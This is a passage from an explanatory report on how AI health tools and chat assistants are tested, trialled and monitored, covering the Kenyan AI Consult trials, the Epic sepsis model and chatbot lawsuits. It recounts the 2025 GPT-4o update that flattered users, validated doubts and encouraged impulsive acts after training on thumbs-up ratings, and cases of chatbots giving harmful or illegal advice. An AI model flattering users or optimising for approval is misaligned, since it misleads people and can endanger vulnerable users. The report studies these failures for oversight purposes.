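The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the programme's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, which is a good reason to continue the first phase but not to start the second. An early status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed no serious safety incidents, but mentioned a lack of robust evidence of benefit and vulnerabilities that outside red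 teamers had found.

The State of Utah has since made changes. Its presentation to the board, *Healthcare AI*, lists an independent evaluation, stricter requirements for access to health records and the removal of one drug. In it, the state also asks for help assessing about 40 new proposals. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October three more companies had pilots and two large health systems had joined.

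### Test schemes in Britain

Utah's scheme gives companies relief from rules for one to three years. The two main British schemes mostly offer companies supervision and advice. The medicines regulator's AI Airlock, which opened in 2024, takes a small number of AI medical devices at a time and works with their makers on a specific problem, such as how to detect invented statements in an LLM's output. The Financial Conduct Authority's AI Live Testing, launched in 2025, supports financial firms that are ready to try AI with real customers.

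Neither scheme amounts to product approval. Their published material mainly covers how to test AI and what evidence to ask for, not how often particular products cause harm. It can help a bank or hospital design a pilot, but a supplier's participation in either scheme should not count as evidence that its product is safe.

### Small releases and the flattering update

A developer of a popular chat assistant can limit how many people a fault reaches by releasing each update to a small share of users first, even though it can't have a doctor watch every conversation. Suppose an update causes serious harm in one conversation in 10,000, and the service has a million conversations a day. A full release would harm about 100 people on the first day, while a release to 1% of users would harm about one.

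A small release is much better at protecting people from rare harms than at detecting them. If the harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, the small release has only about a 10% chance of producing even one case on its first day, and a single case is easy to miss.

In an A/B test, the developer randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, and compares the results. Randomisation makes the comparison fair, but the comparison covers only what the developer measures. OpenAI discovered this limitation in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT.

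OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model before release. OpenAI ran its standard tests of ability and behaviour, checked safety in areas such as suicide and health, and had expert staff try the model. It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. The behaviour tests generally looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, and it decided to trust the test results and user data over the expert testers' impressions.

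The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model turned out to validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions as a quick fix. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

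The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. One change in the update was to train the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped make it more flattering. The test then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result, so a model that had learned to please users would do well. Each change had also looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the harm came from combining them.

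Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and publish known limitations with each update. The first promise matters most because it allows testers' warnings to stop a launch.

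Rollback worked fairly well here because OpenAI had kept the old version and controlled the whole service. A hospital that buys an assistant needs a contract that gives it the same option. Restoring the old version doesn't undo what a user did on the assistant's advice over the weekend, and a 90-day supply of a drug is hard to recall.

### Grounds to proceed or stop

Teams should set these conditions before they see any results, because a team that wants to launch can find an excuse for almost any single failure. For example, the symptom assistant might have to recognise an agreed share of emergencies in each main patient group during its silent trial, and the team might have to pause the trial if records arrive late or the missed emergencies cluster in one group.

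Suppose a team decides to include 500 patients in a supervised pilot and to proceed only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious corrections by the supervisor is below 1%. With no such corrections the bound is 0.6%, and with one it is about 0.9%, so the team can proceed in either case. With two it is about 1.3%, and the team has to fix the fault and start a new count rather than add patients until the bound falls below 1%. The team counts corrections rather than harm because an attentive supervisor should prevent almost all harm, however bad the assistant is.

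A team needs separate evidence before it removes the supervisor. It could let the assistant finish each conversation before the supervisor sees it, and have a nurse ring the patient the same day to take a fresh history. This would cost more than reading the transcript, but it could reveal symptoms the assistant never asked about. A staged release could then begin with the kinds of case that these calls showed the assistant handled well, with someone on duty at weekends who has the authority to switch it off.

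## Randomised trials in working clinics

A pilot without a comparison group can't show what would have happened to the patients without the tool. Suppose a clinic introduces a tool in May, and in June fewer patients come back with fevers that haven't cleared up. The tool may have helped, or the malaria season may have ended. Comparing clinicians who chose to use the tool with those who didn't is little better, because those who chose it may be more careful anyway. If researchers assign the tool at random, such differences balance out on average.

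A randomised trial in live care covers everything between the advice and the outcome, including whether the clinician reads the advice and whether the patient takes the drug. Experiments on written cases can also be randomised but involve no patients, and silent trials can't affect the patients they include.

Researchers often randomise clinicians instead of patients because, as Wang and Baiocchi point out, using a tool can change how a clinician works without it. But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so the trial has to be larger.

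### How many trials there are

*Large language models in medicine* (Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2024) found five published clinical trials of LLMs and 22 under way. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

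*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) counted 73 randomised trials up to 3 April 2026. It included experiments on written cases, so part of the rise from 19 in the earlier count is due to a broader definition. The median trial had 100 participants. Of the 74 published reports, 14 were about clinical decision support. Ten of those used written or standardised cases, and the other four used real consultations. Only 23% of the reports fully described the version of the model.

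### AI Consult and its first audit

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. Its tool, AI Consult, uses an LLM to comment on the officer's notes. In version 1, from February 2024, officers had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in about 60% of visits. Version 2, from January 2025, runs on GPT-4o and checks the notes whenever the officer finishes a field such as diagnosis or medicines. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. A red pop-up blocks the record until the officer acknowledges it.

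Penda's own quality team checked 100 visits with version 1 and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of physicians then reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). At that rate, Penda's team should have found about eight cases, and the chance of finding none is well below one in 1,000. The two groups probably judged harm by different standards, unless the tool changed in between.

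Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 were still in the officers' final notes. The panel also judged that the advice followed local guidelines in all but 14 records, so at least 101 of the records with harmful advice passed the guideline check. In 118 records, a risk in the officer's first notes was completely absent from the final version. The audit had no comparison group, so the difference between 118 and 67 cannot be treated as a net benefit. Without the advice, some officers might have corrected their notes anyway, and others might still have made the harmful choice.

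### The quality-improvement study

From January to April 2025, Penda gave version 2 of AI Consult to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without it across 39,849 visits, although the groups the paper describes add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know about the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that about a third of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error, so the raters were strict.

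After a month, officers who could see the software's red warnings left almost as many unresolved as officers for whom the software recorded them without showing them. Penda then arranged coaching by colleagues and told officers how they ranked against their peers, so the improvement reflects the coaching as well as the software. The share of visits whose first notes triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. This suggests that officers were learning from the tool, which is a good reason to randomise officers rather than patients.

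The main weakness is that the raters saw only notes. A tool that prompts officers to record a follow-up plan will improve the notes even if patients hear nothing new. In the Nigerian study, reviewers of notes saw a benefit that the doctors treating the patients did not. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found in a meta-analysis that AI help improved the quality of documentation while factual error rates stayed at roughly 26% to 36%.

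In Penda's follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not significant, and only about 38% of patients responded. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 raters, 29 of whom were from Kenya.

### The cluster-randomised trial

The third study measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

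The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and two Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event.

| | Audit | Quality-improvement study | Trial |
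|---|---|---|---|
| Visits took place | July–September 2024 | January–April 2025 | April–July 2025 |
| Tool | Version 1, advice on request | Version 2, automatic, with coaching | Version 2, automatic, no added incentives |
| Compared | Notes before and after advice | Officers with and without the tool | Officers with and without the tool |
| Raters | Panel of trained physicians | 108 physicians from several countries | Six Kenyan family physicians |
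| Main outcome | Harmful advice | Errors visible in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |

The paper lists the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began in April, so either the model changed during the trial or the date is wrong.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77).

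### Why the two results point in opposite directions

The likeliest reason is that the two groups came from different mixtures of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. Penda had split officers evenly within each clinic for the earlier study, but the trial's account of its randomisation mentions no such balancing. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

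| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 in 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 in 400 (0.75%) | 10 in 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 in 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the AI group looks worse overall because most of its patients attended the clinic that sees sicker people. The statistical model adjusts for differences between clinics and officers, so the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 is a fairer estimate than the raw rates. Still, the result calls for some caution because its direction depends on the adjustment. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but there were slightly more failures with the tool, and the 23% refers only to the adjusted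 odds.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which the researchers translate to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, and the interval just excludes an effect that large. It doesn't exclude a smaller reduction that would still be worthwhile, given that the model costs four cents per patient to run. The abstract's statement that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure" is therefore too strong. One of the senior researchers told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

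### Better notes, ignored warnings

The six physicians also rated 2,000 sets of notes, and those written with AI Consult scored clearly better for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. More specific checks showed no such gain. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group got the right decision about antibiotics. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults checked in the AI group and 5.5% in the control group. Neither difference was significant, but if treatment had improved as much as the notes, at least some of these results would probably have been better in the AI group.

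The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's choice about whether to follow the advice justified in only 284 cases.

That is a poor result for human review, and it suggests a better model alone would not have helped much, since most of the advice was already good. The 4.2% of alerts with unsafe advice can't be compared directly with the audit's 7.8%, because the tool, sample and rating scale all differed. A review of red alerts also can't find emergencies the tool marked green.

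### What "safe" means here

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that AI assistance "was safe". During the trial, 27 patients went into hospital and six died. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

By the rule of three, no serious harm in 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,560. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so a rate that high could mean four or five serious harms a week. Comparing the groups doesn't narrow this down much. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital, and the confidence interval for the odds with the tool runs from 70% lower to almost double.

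Attributing a single event to advice is also hard. If a green mark reassures an officer who would otherwise have sent a child to hospital, the reviewer sees only the officer's decision. The trial did not set a limit in advance on how much worse the AI group could do, which a non-inferiority trial would have done. The researchers caution that finding no difference isn't evidence of equal safety. "Safe" here means they looked for harm and found none they could link to the tool.

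### Chatbots as treatment

Therabot, a mental-health chatbot from Dartmouth College, is built on an LLM fine-tuned on expert-written therapy dialogues. In a trial published in March 2025, researchers gave it to 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder and put 104 others on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms among users diagnosed with depression.

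This percentage includes improvement that would have happened anyway. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.93 points in the Therabot group and 4.22 points in the waiting-list group, on a scale from 0 to 27. The difference of 3.7 points is still a good result for eight weeks of text messages.

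A waiting list is a weak control, however. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, and people who expect a chatbot in two months may put off seeking other help. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, a plan for a review, warns that an engaging chatbot raises people's expectations in a way that a weak control does not. A fairer trial would give the control group another chatbot. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) did this in a small trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, which randomised 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments only.

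Safety in the Therabot trial depended on staff, who read the chatbot's replies after it had sent them. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, or about once for every four users. The average of 260 messages per user in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) implies a total of about 27,600 messages, or one correction per 2,100. The trial therefore tested the chatbot with staff supervision, and provides little evidence about the safety of releasing it without that supervision. Michael Heinz, who led the study, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

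*Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports on a longer trial of a maternal-health chatbot, with 400 participants. At 12 months, the groups' depression scores differed by only 0.23 points, on the same scale used in the Therabot trial, and their anxiety scores by only 0.10. The groups also didn't differ in emergency visits, check-ups after birth or sleep. These results don't contradict Therabot's, because Therabot's users all started with marked symptoms and probably had more room to improve.

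### A trial that found fewer strokes

The strongest patient outcomes published in 2026 come from a tool that is not an LLM. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues, 2026) randomised 77 Chinese hospitals. In 38 of them, software analysed brain scans to classify the cause of a stroke and recommended treatment based on guidelines. The trial enrolled 21,603 patients between January 2021 and June 2023.

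According to BMJ Group, 2.9% of patients in the hospitals with the tool had another stroke, a heart attack or a related death within three months, compared with 3.9% in the other hospitals. After a year the rates were 4.0% and 5.5%. Drugs that prevent clots can cause bleeding, but bleeding was no more common with the tool. Overall deaths and disability did not differ significantly.

This is a much clearer benefit than AI Consult's, and the trial recorded more than 700 events, compared with 196 treatment failures in Kenya. Oddly, though, the overall score for quality of care rose only from 89.8% to 91.4% while vascular events fell by about a quarter. Staff knew which group their hospital was in, and the American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2024) calls the intervention "multifaceted", so the software may not account for the whole reduction. Differences between hospitals, including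 in care after discharge, could also have contributed.

### Are trials too slow?

Developers replace their models every few months, and critics argue that trial results only apply to products that no longer exist. The AI Consult trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and was published in June 2026, when ChatGPT's default model was already GPT-5.5 Instant. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their result is a "temporal benchmark" and not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

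Publishing the results took longer than running the trial. Enrolment took 12 weeks, submitting the paper took another five months, and the journal took about six more to accept and publish it. Researchers could shorten this delay considerably by preparing the analysis in advance and releasing the results before journal review.

Another reply is that a trial should test the workflow instead of the model version. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that Penda could swap in a different model, and much of what they learned was about when to interrupt an officer and how to get warnings read. Those findings should still apply after GPT-4o is replaced, but only if the new model behaves similarly. A model that produced twice as many red pop-ups might lead officers to dismiss them. Penda could check this before switching by running a silent trial, in which physicians review the cases where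 the two models disagree.

Platform trials save time by keeping one trial running, adding treatments as they appear and dropping others, as researchers did with COVID-19 drugs. Suppose each comparison needs 1,000 patients per group. Testing three model versions in separate trials takes 6,000 patients, while testing them together against one control group takes 4,000. The control patients have to come from the same period as the patients they are compared with, so a version that joins late can't simply reuse earlier control patients.

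A clinic network could also randomise continuously by giving each update to a random half of its clinicians first and comparing the two halves using routine records. At the Kenyan trial's pace, enrolling 139,000 people would take more than three years. Penda sees that many patients in under five months, but following up that many would take about a year if only 38% answered calls, as in the quality-improvement study. Patients would also have to accept a permanent experiment as part of routine care. An ethics committee might reasonably ask for more than a general consent form.

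## Monitoring and incident reports from systems in use

A system stays in use after its trial ends, with new users and perhaps a new model. Monitoring means collecting evidence on how the system behaves in ordinary use, so that the people responsible can correct faults or switch it off. Incident reports and lawsuits add evidence about individual failures, including some that monitoring missed.

### What to record and review

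A monitoring team can investigate only what the system has recorded. For the symptom assistant in the section on safety cases, each log entry should contain the user's messages, the replies, the exact model version, the hidden instructions, any documents the assistant retrieved, and any change that a filter or fixed rule made. Without these details, the team can't tell whether a bad answer came from the model or from an outdated guideline.

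Nobody can read every conversation, so the team takes two samples. It uses a random sample to estimate how often failures occur. In a targeted sample, such as conversations that mention chest pain or led to a complaint, reviewers find more failures per hour of reading but can't tell how common they are overall. Suppose nurses find 6 failures in 300 random conversations and 30 in 300 targeted ones. The best estimate of the overall failure rate is 2%, from the random sample alone. Pooling the two samples would give 6%, which is too high because the targeted conversations were chosen as likely to contain failures.

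The team also tracks signals that don't require anyone to read conversations:

| Signal | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of messages not in English | The change may not affect the advice |
| Outputs | Share of users told to call an ambulance | More users may really be seriously ill |
| Overrides | Share of recommendations that nurses change | A fall may mean that nurses have stopped checking |
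| Complaints | Complaints per 10,000 conversations | People who don't know the advice was wrong can't complain |
| Outcomes | Hospital admissions within 48 hours of advice to stay at home | The information arrives late or never |

A change in inputs can make a tool unusable. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert because COVID-19 had changed its mix of patients and the software, though unchanged, was producing spurious warnings, as Finlayson and colleagues recounted in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021.

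### Setting an alarm threshold

Failure counts vary from week to week by chance, and a team that investigates every rise will soon stop taking rises seriously. A control chart plots the count over time and marks the range to expect if nothing has changed. Suppose nurses grade 400 random conversations a week, and in a normal week about eight of them (2%) contain a failure.

- Expected failures: 400 × 0.02 = 8
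- Standard deviation: √(400 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 2.8
- Upper limit, three standard deviations above the average: 8 + (3 × 2.8) = 16.4

The team therefore investigates if it finds 17 or more failures in a week. How soon that happens depends on how much worse the assistant has become:

| True failure rate | Expected failures in 400 | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
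| 2% (normal) | 8 | 0.3% | About 300 weeks |
| 3% | 12 | 10% | 10 weeks |
| 4% | 16 | 43% | 2.3 weeks |
| 6% | 24 | 95% | 1 week |

The chart rarely gives a false alarm and detects a tripling of the failure rate almost at once, but it is slow to detect smaller changes. If the service has 10,000 conversations a week, a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% causes 100 extra failures a week, and on average about 1,000 extra failures occur before the chart gives an alarm.

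A cumulative chart is better at detecting small, lasting changes. Each week, the team adds the number of failures above ten to a running total, or subtracts the number below ten, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. Weeks with 12, 13, 11 and 14 failures would not trigger the first chart, but they would raise the running total from zero to ten. The team can set the alarm level by simulating several years of normal weeks and choosing a total that they seldom reach.

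Neither chart suits the most serious failures. If the assistant tells someone with obvious heart attack symptoms to stay at home, the team should investigate that one case immediately. The team also needs to decide beforehand who can switch the assistant off, including at night, and where its users will go instead. When OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, it needed a weekend to recognise the problem and another day to restore the old version.

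### Why monitoring is harder than it sounds

The most useful information is what happened to the person, and it is usually the hardest to get. A health service might link a conversation to a hospital admission two days later if it knows who the user was and has permission to connect the records. A lender may wait a year to find out whether a borrower repays, and may approve thousands more loans in the meantime. It can watch for missed first payments instead, but it needs to check whether these predict later defaults.

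When a warning leads doctors to treat a patient in time, the predicted harm doesn't occur, and the warning can look like a false alarm. This can also happen in a silent trial, where doctors don't see the warnings but treat some of the patients anyway. It happens more in live use because the warnings prompt additional treatment. A model retrained on the hospital's records could learn that these patients were never at risk. Randomly withholding some warnings would solve the problem, but this is hard to justify once doctors believe that the warnings save lives.

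Suppliers can change a model without telling the organisations that use it. A simple way to detect this is to run the same few hundred test cases every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. If many more answers change than usual, the system has probably changed. These tests won't reveal faults in situations they don't cover, so the team still needs its random sample.

Privacy limits monitoring, because the conversations that most need review are often the ones people would least want a stranger to read. Anthropic's Clio system, described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations, leave out identifying details and group similar ones, so that analysts see the groups instead of individual chats. This works for finding common patterns of use, but is much less suitable for finding a single dangerous conversation, because Clio hides groups that are too small.

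### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented example of what happens without local checks predates LLM assistants. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

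Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported an AUC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019.

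The alerts looked even worse. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays in all, and only about one flag in eight was correct. Doctors already recognise many cases without help, and the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Singh's explanation for the gap. Epic identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and timed its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore learning to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Singh's team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after doctors had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and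 that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and its onset. The Michigan definition is more relevant to hospitals, though, because they buy the tool to warn them of sepsis their doctors haven't yet recognised.

Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external tests of the first version, so the model ranged from slightly worse than guessing to as good as Epic's best figure. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

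Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. They set the alert threshold in each health system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

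| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the independent results roughly matched or exceeded Epic's own AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Still, between 74% and 87% of the new version's flags were false alarms, depending on the health system. Thresholds also differ so much between hospitals that one can't safely copy another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, the Michigan hospital would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

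Two details make the new model look more accurate than a doctor using it would find it. Epic advises hiding scores in the first hour until a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases gives warnings for only about 42% of all cases there. The definition of sepsis also requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both could help make its own prediction count as correct. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years at all four sites, which suggests that this effect was small.

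In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first. Singh's team needed only records that every customer already had, so any of the hospitals could have run a similar check in its first year.

### How many hospitals check

Surveys suggest that it is becoming more common for hospitals to check AI tools locally. In a 2025 paper in *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals and found that 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. In the 2024 survey, reported by the US health department's technology office in 2025, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and 79% of those hospitals said they evaluated or monitored it after introducing it.

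These figures probably overstate how well hospitals check their tools, because the hospitals reported them themselves and "evaluated or monitored" covers everything from a weekly control chart to a single review. The questions were also about predictive tools such as Epic's, which produce a score that staff can compare with an outcome, whereas a chart summary or a prose answer takes much longer to check.

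### Estimates from ChatGPT conversations

Companies that run chat assistants see far more conversations than any hospital, but publish little about them. One exception is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
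| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI had announced earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. With that many users, the percentages would amount to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. Some people fall into more than one category.

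OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, having outside clinicians review them, and searching ChatGPT traffic for matches. It acknowledges that a search that finds a useful share of rare cases will also flag some harmless ones. Small errors can greatly change estimates of such low rates. A search that found 90% of users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others would report about 0.15% even if the true rate were only 0.05%. If the search made no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, a reported rate of 0.15% would mean a true rate of 0.3%. OpenAI did not publish error rates for the search, so the estimates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

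These figures also describe users and don't measure harm, since someone who writes about suicide may be looking for help and may get it. OpenAI estimated that its October update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable replies in live traffic by 65% for mental health emergencies and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, but it didn't give the rates before or after. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of the replies. This is modest for a choice between "desirable" and "undesirable", because two raters who each approved 70% of replies at random would agree 58% of the time.

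The post has not led to a regular series of measurements. OpenAI warned that its methods would change and that later measurements might not be comparable, and it again gave percentages without starting rates when it announced improvements in May 2026. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of Claude conversations were about emotional support, advice or companionship, a much broader category. An outside reader therefore can't tell whether ChatGPT or Claude handles people in crisis better, or whether either improved in 2026.

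### Wrong answers about rules

Individual cases can provide details that company averages leave out. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal in British Columbia established most of the facts. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, and Air Canada refused the refund.

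Air Canada argued it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812 including interest and fees. The missing safeguard was a check that the chatbot's answer agreed with the page it linked to. A year before the ruling, an employee had told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The tribunal did not establish what kind of software the chatbot was, so the case is not evidence about LLMs in particular.

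New York City launched an LLM chatbot for business owners in October 2023 and said that it drew on more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024 journalists at The Markup found that it told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. Using official sources was evidently not enough to prevent these errors, and the remaining safeguard was a notice that answers might be wrong, which is little use to someone who is asking because they don't know the law.

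The city strengthened the notice and kept the chatbot running. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down to save money. The Markup's tests showed that the chatbot gave illegal advice, but not how many business owners received such advice or acted on it.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* retells a medical case report from 2025. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, then arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital.

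The poisoning is certain, but ChatGPT's role is less certain because the doctors never saw the conversation. When they put a similar question to GPT-3.5, its answer included bromide and noted that the context mattered, but did not include a specific health warning or a question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning. If the man's conversation was similar, the missing safeguard was a question about what he meant to do. Tests with simulated patients have found the same weakness in newer models.

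There is no record of a specific correction by OpenAI. Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, and none of them made the same mistake, though their answers left out other things. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a more serious claim from a lawsuit that same autumn, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. No court has tested the allegation.

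### The suicide cases

The first major case concerned Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not decide whether the app caused the death.

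Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. In January 2026, court filings showed that it and Google had agreed to settle this case and several others. The settlements compensated families but produced no public finding on which safeguard had failed.

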